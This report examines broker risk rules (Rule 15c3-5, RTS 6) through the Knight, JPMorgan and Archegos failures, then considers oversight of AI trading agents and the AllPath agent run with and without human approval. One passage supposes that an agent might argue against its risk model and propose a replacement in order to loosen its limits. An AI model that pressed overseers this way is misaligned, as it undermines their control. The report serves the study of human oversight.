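The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) contains the full rule. *Title 17* (2026) of the eCFR, the code's continuously updated online version, still listed it under the same number and title in July 2026. The rule covers brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, whether they trade with their own money or for customers. Their systems must reject any order that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital threshold, as well as orders that have an unreasonable price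 or size or appear to be duplicates.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". If an investment fund sends its orders through a broker, the broker sets the limits on those orders and the fund cannot change them. The fund may also set its own limits, but they do not replace the broker's.

The rule lets a broker delegate only specific regulatory checks to a customer, such as a check that an investor is allowed to trade a particular share. The customer must itself be a registered broker and must have better access to the investor behind the order. The two firms need a written contract, and the first broker remains responsible if the checks fail. The first broker can never delegate the credit and capital limits to a customer.

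A broker can still use another company's software. According to a National Law Review summary of answers from SEC staff, the broker must keep exclusive control of any outside tool and check for itself whether the tool works, rather than simply trust the supplier's assurances. The staff also said a broker cannot delegate regulatory checks to a customer trading for its own account.

The rule is much less specific about who controls the limits inside the broker. Its text does not prevent a broker's trading desk from setting the limits on its own trades. A broker that runs its own trading agent could therefore satisfy the exclusive control requirement without an independent veto holder. By contrast, a neighbouring rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, for dealers in privately negotiated derivatives, calls for people "independent from or senior to" the trading units to carry out risk management.

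Brokers must review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight had done this only months before the failure. Its compliance staff focused on listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended, and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A senior member of the business unit under review also had to approve the reviewers' work, which gave the trading side influence over its own assessment.

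Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to produce live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send faulty orders. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied. The SEC found that the wording was an unintentional drafting error that the chief executive had not noticed.

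### The European rule

Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, known in the industry as RTS 6 (regulatory technical standard 6), is the European regulation whose order gates and kill switch earlier sections described. It has applied since January 2018. It covers many of the same dangers as the American rule but gives more detailed instructions, including on the stages at which Knight failed.

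| Failure at Knight | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One server kept the old code | General duty to manage the risks of market access | A designated person reviews material changes before they go live |
| The router kept filling completed orders | Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions |
| The $2m limit could not block orders | Reject orders that exceed thresholds set in advance | Block or cancel orders that endanger the firm's risk thresholds |
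| Staff received no automatic exposure alerts | Send trade reports to surveillance staff immediately | Alert staff to unexpected trading within five seconds |
| Staff had no emergency procedure | General duty to have supervisory procedures | Have a kill switch and test shutdown plans every year |

The limit on repeated executions most closely matches Knight's fault. Under the European Commission regulation, a strategy that reaches the limit stays off until a designated staff member turns it back on. A kill switch that only cancelled waiting orders would have been less useful, because the router would have kept sending new ones until someone shut it down.

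Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must monitor it in real time. The trader is likely to know what the algorithm should be doing, while the risk function has less reason to defend it. At the rate Knight was losing money, it would have lost about $0.9 million before a five-second alert arrived. Someone would still have had to read the alert, decide what to do and act. Firms must therefore test how staff contact each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. Compliance staff must also always be able to reach someone with access to the kill switch.

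Under RTS 6, a broker that lets clients send orders electronically under its trading code must put every order through its own limits, which only the broker may set or change. This is close to the American requirement for exclusive control. Within the firm, RTS 6 also bars the risk function that monitors an algorithm from reporting to the algorithm's trader.

After a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022, European supervisors reviewed firms' pre-trade controls. They found that most firms had such controls, but the governance of them was not always robust. In response, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) gives more specific, though non-binding, guidance.

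ESMA distinguishes between hard blocks and soft blocks. Traders must not be able to override or remove a hard block, or avoid it by splitting a large order into small pieces, and any change to one should involve the risk and compliance functions. A soft block warns traders at a lower threshold and lets them continue. Using both gives people time to act on a warning and still protects the firm if they do nothing. With a $7.5 million cap, for example, a firm could alert the risk officer at $7 million.

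The briefing also says that firms should compare the total of the child orders with the parent order, a check Knight lacked, so that a loop cannot keep trading after the parent order is complete. ESMA says that the head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders. It also does not accept an IT department as the independent risk function, because IT staff lack the powers and procedures to challenge a trader. Knight had relied mainly on its technology team during the incident.

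### When an agent changes its own strategy

Regulators wrote both rules for conventional algorithms, and ESMA notes that RTS 6 does not specifically address AI. Much of them still works for a trading agent because the limits apply to orders, regardless of the reasoning behind them. If an agent buys shares in large companies on Monday and shorts small ones on Tuesday, a $15 million cap on gross exposure applies on both days.

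An agent can still fall under the European rules if a human approves its orders. ESMA counts trading as algorithmic when a computer chooses the price, quantity or timing of an order, even if a trader then authorises it. A system that only points out an opportunity is outside the definition if the execution is not algorithmic either.

Rule 15c3-5 makes no exception for orders from a customer's AI agent, so the agent must not be able to change the broker's limits. Brokers' wider duties are less clear. In June 2026 two members of the US Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC whether a customer's use of an outside AI agent changes a broker's legal obligations, and whether it had required or recommended safeguards such as position limits and trade approval.

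It is harder to decide when an agent has changed enough to need a new review. RTS 6 requires firms to test an algorithm before a substantial update and to record who made and who approved each material software change. These requirements work when a programmer installs a new version, but an agent can change its behaviour by storing a new lesson in its memory, without anyone changing the software. It might switch from buying shares that have risen to buying shares that have fallen, and the firm would have no person to record as having made the change.

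ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include changing how an algorithm chooses its trades, adding new types of assets and retraining a machine learning model. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If a firm treated every new idea as a material change, the agent would have to stop and wait for a review each time, but if it treated none of them that way, its test results would soon be out of date. An annual review would be too infrequent for an agent that can revise its strategy every evening.

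The limits that RTS 6 requires offer a partial solution. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm can trade, the number of venues it can use, the size of its positions, and the price, value and number of its orders. A firm could let an agent change its strategy freely within those limits and require a review before it exceeds them. For example, the agent could switch among 100 approved shares, but the gate would block its first options order until staff had tested how it trades options.

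This approach would not catch every dangerous change. An agent holding $1 million in each of ten unrelated companies could replace them with ten oil producers without breaching any of its limits, even though the new positions would probably fall at the same time. Someone independent of the trading team therefore needs to watch for changes in what the agent holds and how it trades. ESMA expects firms to count how often their pre-trade controls block orders. A sudden increase in blocked orders could be an early sign that the agent has changed its approach, and a person would often have time to investigate because the gate would already be limiting the damage.

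Neither rule specifies how much money an agent should have at risk. The American rule requires "appropriate" thresholds and is meant mainly to limit the broker's exposure. A customer who trades without borrowing could lose an entire account without owing the broker anything. RTS 6 requires firms to base their limits on their capital, strategy, experience and tolerance for risk, but lets them choose the amounts. An agent can therefore comply with every technical control while steadily losing money, so someone still has to decide when to reduce its exposure.

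## JPMorgan in 2012 and Credit Suisse in 2021: risk officers who did not stop the losses

JPMorgan Chase and Credit Suisse both set limits, measured exposure against them and employed risk officers outside the trading desks to decide when exposure had grown too large. JPMorgan still lost at least $6.2 billion on one portfolio in 2012, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on one client in 2021. Both banks had weeks or months of warnings, unlike Knight Capital, which had minutes to react.

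### JPMorgan and the London Whale

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013) reconstructed the first case in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios, run from London, held credit derivatives, contracts whose value changes as investors worry more or less that companies won't repay their debts. The portfolio's positions were so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale.

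The portfolio's net size, measured by the amount of debt its contracts covered, grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011. Late that year the bank told the office to cut its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. The traders estimated that selling about a third of the portfolio would cost roughly $500 million, so they bought new positions to offset the old ones instead. The values of the old and new positions did not move together as the traders had hoped, and by the end of March 2012 the portfolio had reached $157 billion.

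The office's main limit was on value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for four days in a row. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit from $125 million to $140 million.

A few days later the office switched to a new VaR model that its own staff had developed. The office's measured VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach without anyone selling a position. The new model relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and its errors understated the risk. In May JPMorgan went back to the old model and revised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

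Other measures gave clearer warnings. One limit capped how much the portfolio could gain or lose from a small change in the cost of insuring companies' debt. The portfolio exceeded that limit by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in mid-April. In February another model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the actual loss. The office's head of market risk dismissed the figure as "garbage". In the first four months of 2012 the office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times.

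On 23 March Ina Drew, who ran the office, ordered the traders to stop trading. This left the existing positions open, as a kill switch would. The bank first reported a loss of about $0.7 billion for the first quarter, then restated it to about $1.4 billion because the traders had valued their positions too generously. Even on the higher figure, more than three-quarters of the final loss came after that quarter ended. Other firms knew roughly what JPMorgan held and that it would eventually have to sell.

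The best time for a veto was in January, when the portfolio first exceeded the bank's limit and was about a third of its later size. Dimon and Hogan had the authority to insist on a reduction, but they raised the limit instead. Selling a third of the portfolio would have cost about $500 million, and the remainder could still have lost money. Refusing new purchases would have cost much less and kept the portfolio from tripling.

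The people in the office who were best placed to object had little authority. The office had no chief risk officer of its own until January 2012, and the person it then appointed had little experience in risk management. Drew, whose traders were breaching the office's limits, was one of the people who approved those limits. None of the limits was specific to the derivatives portfolio, and they covered a much larger pool of investments. Each breach therefore led to a discussion about whether the limit or the measurement was right, and the traders kept buying in the meantime.

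### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse lost money on trades chosen by its client Archegos Capital Management, which managed the fortune of the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang. The bank was Archegos's prime broker, meaning it lent to the fund and helped it trade. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for a committee of the bank's board and published its findings as Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). The bank acknowledged those findings the same day in its *Response to the Paul Weiss report* (2021).

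Archegos traded mainly through swaps. Under such a contract, the bank pays the client if a share rises, and the client pays the bank if it falls. The bank usually buys the share itself, so that its gain on the share covers what it owes the client. If the share falls and the client cannot pay, the bank bears the loss on the share.

Initial margin, a deposit from the client at the start, protects the bank against this. Suppose a client with a $10 billion position stops paying, and the shares fall 30% before the bank can sell them. With a 20% margin, the bank holds $2 billion against a $3 billion fall and loses $1 billion. With a 7.5% margin, it holds $0.75 billion and loses $2.25 billion.

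In 2019 Archegos asked Credit Suisse for lower margins, arguing that another bank offered them. Credit Suisse cut its standard margin rate on Archegos's swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The cut was defensible at the time, because the swaps were mostly bets on falling prices and partly offset shares that Archegos had bought through another part of the bank. The bank's analysis showed that the combined margin was almost three times what it would lose in a severe market fall. The bank also kept the right to end the swaps on any day and to demand more margin at three days' notice.

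During 2020 Archegos used the cheaper swaps to bet on rising prices, so the two parts of its portfolio no longer offset each other, but the margin did not change. The margin was static because the bank fixed it in dollars when each swap began. If a client deposits $7.50 against a $100 share and the share doubles, the deposit covers only 3.75% of the position. By September 2020 the average margin on Archegos's swaps had fallen to 5.9%, and its gross exposure at Credit Suisse had reached $9.5 billion.

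### Six months of breaches

Two groups watched this exposure. Prime Services Risk, a unit inside the business, set margins and dealt with the client. Credit Risk Management, which was independent of the business, set two limits on how much the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted. One capped potential exposure, a statistical estimate of the loss that ignored the worst 5% of outcomes. The other capped the loss in a specified market fall, after subtracting the margin.

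| 2020 | Measured exposure | Limit | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Potential exposure over $200m | $20m | The business said it was comfortable with the margins |
| July | $828m in a severe crash | $250m | Staff discussed a new way to set margins, then let it drop |
| August | Potential exposure just under $530m | $20m | Risk staff objected to further growth at the same margins |
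| September | Nearly $500m in a milder fall | $250m | A senior committee discussed Archegos and set no deadline |

The last figure is lower than July's because the bank had changed the test. The business had asked risk staff to judge Archegos by a "Bad Week" in the market instead of a severe crash, arguing that Archegos held shares in large companies that were easy to sell. Risk staff agreed, but Archegos still failed the easier test. Staff had also lost faith in the potential exposure figures after the bank changed how it calculated them in January 2020, so they paid less attention to them even though Archegos's potential exposure was more than 25 times its limit.

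Some staff did object. The credit analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that Prime Services Risk had too few experienced people and that a salesperson was running it. After the unit's head died in early 2020, the business had indeed replaced him with an executive who had spent years selling services to Archegos. The supervisor agreed that the unit was managing Archegos badly. When he and the analyst raised this with the unit, its staff said they were making progress.

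The swap traders exercised a small veto by repeatedly refusing to trade certain shares with Archegos at the existing margins, but Archegos kept buying others. The bank also asked Archegos to short some stock indices to offset its purchases. These short positions reduced the measured exposure to a general market fall but gave little protection if Archegos's few large holdings fell by themselves. The request also gave Archegos a reason to enlarge its total position, much as JPMorgan's traders had enlarged theirs by adding offsetting trades.

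The investment bank's chief risk officer co-chaired the senior committee that met in September. Credit Suisse had created the committee after another client, Malachite, defaulted that March and cost the bank $214 million, over 30 times the $6.9 million it had earned from that client. The committee was meant to find clients whose risk was large relative to the revenue they brought in. It asked risk staff to report any changes and to discuss Archegos again at some future meeting, which took place almost six months later.

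### Raising the limits

While Archegos was over its limits, the bank raised several of them. In the autumn of 2020 the business and Credit Risk Management twice supported a temporary increase in the stress-loss limit of one of the bank's British subsidiaries. Risk staff argued that a sudden margin increase could permanently damage the relationship with the client. A senior risk officer in Britain approved the higher limit without comment. In December the bank finished moving the swaps to another subsidiary with a higher limit of $800 million, and Archegos immediately exceeded that too.

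In January 2021 Credit Risk Management downgraded Archegos's credit rating and, in the same review, recommended raising its potential exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million. The bank's guidance allowed only $10 million for a fund with the new rating, so the increase required an exception, which the investment bank's chief risk officer approved. Risk staff also doubled the stress limit to $500 million.

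In February, risk staff pushed harder and proposed asking Archegos for $1 billion of extra margin. The business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business" and requested $750 million instead. Archegos provided $500 million, mostly by reclassifying money it already kept at the bank.

Software engineers calculated that Archegos would owe another $3 billion if the bank used the same rules for the swaps as it already did for Archegos's ordinary shares. They gave this figure to the head of Prime Services Risk, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone in the business shared it with the independent risk staff. The head of Prime Services Risk had an analyst design gentler rules that would require $1.3 billion, but Archegos ignored the proposal. In March the senior committee decided that the bank should ask for $250 million if Archegos still hadn't responded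 by the middle of the following week.

As Archegos's shares rose, Credit Suisse owed it the gains, and some of that money had stayed at the bank as a cushion. Between 11 and 19 March, Archegos withdrew $2.4 billion. Every payment needed approval from both Prime Services Risk and Credit Risk Management, so the independent risk staff had a veto, but they approved every payment. Their veto was limited because Archegos had a contractual right to money above its required margin. To keep that money, the bank would first have had to use its right to raise the requirement.

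Archegos's largest holdings began to fall on 22 March. Two days later, Archegos told Credit Suisse that it could not meet the next day's demands for money. The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer learned of the problem that evening, and neither could recall having heard of Archegos before. On 26 March the bank declared a default and began to sell.

### Where Credit Suisse could have stepped in

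The end of August 2020 was a much better time to act than March 2021. By then, Archegos had been over its limits for months, and risk staff had already objected to more growth. Its gross exposure at the bank was about $9.5 billion, and its largest positions equaled two to four days of total trading in those shares. By March, the exposure was about $21 billion. If Credit Suisse had held it at $9.5 billion and lost the same share of it, the loss would have been about $2.5 billion. This estimate is crude because share prices and margins had also changed.

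By early 2021, using the veto had itself become risky. Archegos estimated that it would need two weeks to a month to sell everything, up from a few days in earlier years. The credit analyst worried that Archegos held the same shares at other banks, and that if those banks also raised their margin requirements, it would have to sell and push prices down. Archegos did hold the same shares at other banks, and it later told its banks that it had $120 billion of gross exposure, supported by only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money. Credit Suisse could see only the part on its own books, which was less than a fifth of that exposure.

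Credit Risk Management set the limits, but Prime Services, which wanted to keep Archegos as a client, was responsible for enforcing them. The independent risk staff could refuse to raise a limit but never did, and a refusal would not have forced Archegos to sell anything. The bank also needed either a rule that blocked new swaps during a breach or an executive willing to order Archegos to reduce its positions. The investment bank's chief risk officer attended both committee meetings but neither imposed such a rule nor ordered a reduction.

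Credit Suisse staff risked losing a valuable client within days by insisting on more margin, but faced no penalty for granting another month unless Archegos collapsed. After it did, the bank removed nine executives, penalised 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*. The bank also capped clients' gross exposure and set strict deadlines for ending limit breaches. Either rule could have forced a decision had it been in place in the summer of 2020.

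### Do stronger risk officers reduce risk?

Two failures can't show whether risk officers usually help, because nobody investigates the losses they prevent. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested the question on 72 publicly traded US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, between 1995 and 2010.

Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of the strength of each company's risk function in each year. It included whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included the financial experience of the directors on the board's risk committee and how often the committee met. High pay counted as a sign of the officer's standing, which is compatible with the rule that a risk officer's pay should not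 depend on trading profits.

The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next. Those with a higher index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares performed better. Companies with stronger risk functions therefore did not seem to give up profit for safety, at least over a period that included a severe crisis. They might have looked worse in a sample that covered only good years.

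These results do not prove that appointing a powerful risk officer makes a bank safer. A cautious board may both hire a strong officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer could be a sign of caution rather than its cause. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between companies, and used statistical methods meant to account for the effect of past risk on the index. Neither step can rule out a change in the board's attitude that affected both the officer's standing and the bank's risk. The sample included only large American companies. The index measured the officer's rank and resources, not whether anyone ever refused a trade, and both JPMorgan and Credit Suisse had chief risk officers when they lost money.

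### Whether distance makes a risk officer ignorant

An old objection to independent risk officers is that they know too little about the trades to challenge them. A trader follows a market all day, while an officer who sees a summary once a week may block a sensible position or accept a bad explanation. The Credit Suisse case partly supports this objection. The bank's risk committees worked with data four to six weeks old, and its standard tests assumed that all shares would fall together, so they missed the danger in Archegos's few large holdings. Risk staff also accepted the argument that index positions made the portfolio safer.

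Yet Prime Services Risk, the group closest to Archegos, misjudged it most. It spoke to the client constantly and could pass whatever it learned to the independent staff, but it proposed gentler tests and asked for less margin. According to Credit Suisse's report, the independent staff also knew things the business did not. They could see how much money Archegos had and how concentrated its overall portfolio was, which the bank withheld from the business so that traders could not profit from the information. The credit analyst used it to identify the risk that Archegos held the same shares elsewhere. At JPMorgan, the office's own risk manager had the expertise but still dismissed an estimate that proved accurate.

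A veto over exposure also requires less knowledge than a veto over individual trades. At Credit Suisse, it was enough to know that Archegos had a position four times as large as the next client's, was far over its limits and would take weeks to sell out of, without predicting that a particular media company's shares would fall. An officer still needs enough expertise to recognize when a measurement is wrong and when two positions will not offset each other. A bank can provide that expertise by hiring former traders into the risk function, giving them current data and letting them consult specialists. Credit Suisse had a separate team with expertise in this kind of risk, but nobody asked it to assess Archegos.

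### If the trader had been an AI agent

When a position breached its limit at JPMorgan or Credit Suisse, people discussed the breach while the position kept growing, until somebody stopped it. An order gate would have blocked further growth unless somebody raised the limit. Credit Suisse could have used a gate even without AI, since it had to agree to each new swap.

But a gate moves the commercial pressure onto the person who can raise the limit, and both banks gave in to that pressure. An agent's operators may ask for a higher limit after a good month or warn that a profitable opportunity will be gone by the afternoon. A firm could require that someone more senior than the veto holder, and outside the trading side, approve any increase while the account is in breach. An expiry date alone would not be enough. JPMorgan's January increase was temporary, but by the time it ended, the new model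 had made the old limit irrelevant.

A firm that limits its own trading agent doesn't risk losing a client. A broker whose customers run agents is closer to Credit Suisse's position, because a customer who dislikes a limit can move the account to a competitor with looser limits.

Disputes over measurement could become more frequent with AI trading agents. An agent that can write code and analyse data could find a flaw in the risk model, propose a replacement and explain within minutes why the new one is better. The flaw might be real. Credit Suisse staff suspected that the bank's potential exposure figures were flawed. An officer who has to settle each argument before enforcing the limit will fall behind, especially when responsible for many agents. Credit Suisse's risk analysts also struggled to keep up as the bank gave each of them more clients.

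The officer can avoid some of these arguments by keeping a second limit on a quantity that is hard to dispute, such as gross exposure. This measure is crude, but it would have shown the growth in both portfolios. The old limit should also stay in force while staff test any new model, and the people who run the agent should not approve the replacement. JPMorgan's traders influenced the reported value of their own holdings, so the prices used to value an agent's positions should come from a source that neither the agent nor its operators control.

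A large position is no easier to sell when an AI agent holds it. The agent may build the position faster than a human team would, which makes it more important to base position limits on how quickly the market could absorb a sale. If several agents hold the same shares, they may all try to sell at once.

The officer can at least see everything an agent holds if the agent trades through one account at one firm. But when an owner runs the same strategy through several brokers, each broker sees only its own part of the position, as Credit Suisse did with Archegos.

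## AllPath: one trading agent run with and without human approval

AllPath is a personal AI trading agent that reviews its own results every night and proposes changes to its strategies. For two and a half weeks in August 2026, those changes took effect only if a person approved them, and then for the next five weeks they took effect automatically. Independent researchers Tian Zhang and Meng Li describe both periods in *AllPath*, and they know of no earlier published account of a deployed trading agent run both with and without human approval.

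Zhang was also the operator, the person who approved or rejected the agent's proposals. The agent traded in a paper account, which simulates trades at live market prices without real money. A second account, the shadow account, copied Zhang's real holdings but could not send orders, so Zhang placed any approved trades by hand. Zhang and Li point out that people with money at stake might check proposals more carefully, or become anxious and override the agent more often.

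### How the system works

Each strategy is a text file containing a thesis for why the account should own the shares, rules for buying and selling them, an authorization level, and a status. The software comes with an example strategy for the chipmaker Nvidia. Its rules are to buy $8,000 of shares if the account holds none and the price is below $205, sell 30% of the position once it has gained 40%, and sell everything if the price falls below $170.

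A rules engine, which contains no AI model, checks the rules of every active strategy against live prices. During the study, it ran every 15 to 60 minutes while the market was open. When a rule's conditions are met, the authorization level determines whether the engine notifies the operator, queues an order for approval or sends the order itself. Each rule fires once, and someone then has to re-arm it by hand. Because prices can move between checks, a stop-loss, a rule that sells after a price fall, can sell below its set price. If Nvidia fell from $171 to $160 between two checks, a stop-loss set at $170 would sell at about $160.

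The operator can also talk to the chat agent, which looks up information and can propose orders or strategy changes but not approve them.

The nightly review is a separate AI session that runs after the market closes. Code gives it a briefing with the day's trades, price moves, pending orders and the full text of every strategy. The model (Claude Opus 5 during the study) can then do up to 12 rounds of research before it writes a report. It can propose a change to a strategy, but it has no tools for placing orders or approving anything.

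Every order, whatever its source, has to pass an order gate, which limits the value of each order, the number of trades a day, the price paid for options, and total option exposure as a share of the account's equity. Orders that close an option position are exempt from the value caps but not from the daily limit on trades. If the account had used up its trades for the day, it could be stuck in a losing option until the next morning. Orders that lower risk should therefore be exempt from limits on the number of trades as well as their value.

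Zhang and Li list no cap on total exposure to shares among the gate's limits. If the gate allowed orders of up to $8,000 and five trades a day, the agent could buy $40,000 of shares a day, or $200,000 in a week, without breaching either limit, as long as the account had the money. AllPath's gate therefore protects against one oversized order much better than against a long series of ordinary ones.

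### Who may change each part

At JPMorgan and Credit Suisse, the people who wanted larger positions helped loosen the limits. AllPath's design gives the agent no influence over its most important limits but some influence over others.

| Part of the system | Who can propose a change | What the change must pass |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy's thesis and rules | Nightly review or chat agent | Code checks, then the operator. In the second period, the nightly review's proposals needed only the code checks |
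| A strategy's authorization level and status | Operator only | The operator's confirmation, for switching a strategy on or off |
| The order gate's caps and the choice of AI models | Operator only | None: the operator edits the settings |
| The agent's memory | Any of the AI sessions | A code check for planted instructions |

For a strategy change, the code checks only that nobody has edited the file since the agent wrote its proposal, that the version number goes up, and that nothing but the thesis and rules is different. The agent can therefore tighten a stop-loss but cannot give a strategy permission to trade without approval. A proposal to buy the same share at any price would also pass these checks, and only the order gate would limit the damage.

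This leaves a gap in the limits on position size. Some strategies cap exposure with rules such as "buy only while this share is less than 20% of the account". Because the cap is part of the strategy's rules, the agent can propose to raise it, and in the second period such a change could take effect with no human involved. A cap that the agent must not change has to be in the order gate.

The agent can also change its behaviour through its memory. By the end of the study, it had written 141 general lessons for the paper account, along with notes on individual shares and strategies. The AI sessions can use these lessons and notes in later proposals. The operator can read and edit them but does not have to approve them, so even in the first period human approval covered only part of what shaped the agent's decisions.

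### Six proposals and two vetoes

The nightly review made six proposals between 11 and 27 August. The operator approved four and rejected two.

The first approved proposal corrected the mismatch between percentages and decimals that had disabled one strategy's position caps. The agent found this mistake itself, on its first review of a newly written strategy. It also proposed removing a rule that bought more shares as the price rose, because a purchase under that rule had just raised the position's average cost by 2.4%. An agent can evidently help find faults in its own limits even when it cannot set them.

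The two rejected proposals were about the chipmakers TSMC (21 August) and Nvidia (27 August). Both strategies were set up to buy in stages as the price fell, but the shares had risen so far that none of the planned purchases was likely to happen. In each case, the agent proposed an extra purchase close to the current price, on the grounds that this was a sensible entry point rather than chasing a rising share. For Nvidia, it also proposed raising the caps on position size.

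Both proposals passed every code check. The operator rejected them because he believed that the chip industry moves in cycles, that the rally was temporary, and that the agent should wait for prices to fall. None of the code checks were based on those beliefs. The agent's argument was consistent too, but the agent and the operator disagreed about where prices would go.

This veto covered the choice of trades as well as risk. A risk officer with no opinion on chip shares would have had no reason to block the TSMC purchase if it fitted under the exposure cap, but could have refused the higher caps on Nvidia without predicting its price. Zhang and Li do not report the account's returns, so their paper doesn't show whether the vetoes saved or lost money. The operator wrote down the explanation from memory on 12 September, 22 days after the first veto and 16 days after the second.

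### What approval cost in time

The operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on a proposal. The fastest decision took 11 minutes and the slowest 80.7 hours, over a weekend.

An 8.8-hour wait matters little for changes proposed in the evening. American stock exchanges close at 4 p.m. and open at 9:30 the next morning, so a proposal made at 6 p.m. would be approved well before trading began. But an 80.7-hour wait that started at 6 p.m. on a Friday would end early on Tuesday, after the account had traded all of Monday under the old rules. That delay would matter most if the proposal was meant to reduce risk.

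Approving individual orders was more costly, because prices moved while the operator was deciding. Only 12 stock orders went through approval during the study, and the operator rejected one. The agent recorded delays of about 20 to 120 minutes in a note in its memory. In one case, a rule was meant to sell shares of the memory chip maker Micron above $1,050, but they sold at $1,038, at least 1.1% lower. The agent concluded in its note that it should treat trigger prices as approximate.

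The approval screen helps with this problem by recalculating the figures each time someone opens it. In a demonstration, a rule triggers an order to buy $2,000 of shares in the chipmaker AMD when the price is $154.62. By the time the operator looks, the price is $164.15. The screen shows the 6.2% difference, so the operator can tell that the reason for the purchase no longer applies. But it does not show the account's total exposure or how much room remains under any cap. Someone using it to control risk would have to look those up elsewhere.

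All other stock orders came from rules that the engine could carry out itself, subject only to the order gate. Option orders never went to the operator. AllPath can only buy options, so the most it can lose on one is the price it paid, which the gate caps. Trading without order approval is common among similar systems. Of the 26 options-trading systems that Wang and Saxena examined, 17 can execute trades with no mandatory human step.

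People may also pay less attention to single actions than to plans. AllPath's operator rejected one of 12 orders but two of six strategy changes. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar difference: users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to take a single action but reject 39% of its plans. This may be partly because most single actions are harmless. Even so, both cases suggest that a person with limited time should prioritize reviewing strategy changes and exposure limits over individual orders.

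### Five weeks without approval

From the evening of 27 August until 2 October, the nightly review's proposals took effect as soon as they passed the code checks. The review made 56 proposals, 32 for the paper account and 24 for the shadow account. The code checks rejected none of them, and each proposal took about two minutes to apply.

On the paper account, the agent's proposals rose from about two and a half a week to about six. The change in approval policy may not be the reason, since the market was different too. Chip shares rallied in August, and Zhang and Li say the mix of proposals shifted with the market. For the same reason, they do not claim that either arrangement was safer.

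Proposals from the chat agent still needed approval throughout. In the second period, the operator approved 53 of its 57 proposals and rejected one, while newer drafts replaced the other three. The proposals came out of the operator's own conversations with the chat agent, so the high approval rate is not a sign that he had stopped checking.

The 56 automatic revisions affected 20 strategies. Every revision rewrote the thesis, and 49 also edited existing rules. Four edits moved a stop-loss closer to the current price, and five moved one further away.

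Moving a stop-loss further from the current price can increase the potential loss without changing exposure. Suppose an account holds 40 shares at $200 each, with a stop-loss at $180. It has $8,000 of exposure and should lose about $800 before the stop-loss sells the shares. If the agent moves the stop-loss to $160, the exposure is still $8,000 but the potential loss doubles to about $1,600. A person who watched only the exposure figure would miss the change.

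A firm could let an agent tighten a stop-loss immediately but require human approval to loosen one. AllPath applied both kinds of edit automatically. A tighter stop-loss can trigger a needless sale when the price dips briefly, but mistakenly tightening one leaves less money at risk than mistakenly loosening it.

The agent also added 19 rules in this period, and the operator later removed 11 of them through the chat agent. Those 11 rules stayed in place for a median of eight days (range 1 to 17). The largest case began on 31 August, when the nightly review gave four strategies a rule for selling options. The operator removed it from all four on 8 September.

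On review, the human operator removed 11 of the rules the agent had added, a large share of its additions, although all of them had passed the code checks. This does not prove that the 11 rules were bad, because the operator may have reorganised a strategy for other reasons. The operator never reversed an edit to the conditions of an existing rule.

The eight days cannot be compared directly with the 8.8 hours in the first period. A proposal has no effect on the account while it waits for approval, but a rule that someone removes after eight days has been in force the whole time and may have traded. Reviewing a change afterwards lets the reviewer see how it worked in practice, but the account can lose money in the meantime. If a new rule can buy $8,000 of shares once, it can lose at most $8,000 before the review. If it can buy again every day, the loss could be several times larger.

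A European trading firm could not adopt AllPath's second arrangement for material changes, because the European Commission regulation requires a person to review them first. That rule does not apply to a private person experimenting with simulated money.

### The drawdown breaker

AllPath's main protection in the second period was its drawdown breaker. Once the account's drawdown passes a set threshold, the nightly review's proposals again wait for human approval. With a 10% threshold, for example, an account that had peaked at $100,000 would trip the breaker just below $90,000.

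Trading continues after the breaker trips, which keeps the stop-losses working. The same rules engine buys shares and carries out stop-losses, so a complete halt would disable both. The breaker stops a losing agent from rewriting its strategies without supervision, but it does not reduce exposure. A rule set to buy $8,000 of shares after a price fall can still buy them when the account is down 11%. To reduce the money at risk, an account could add a clamp that lowers the exposure cap at the same drawdown.

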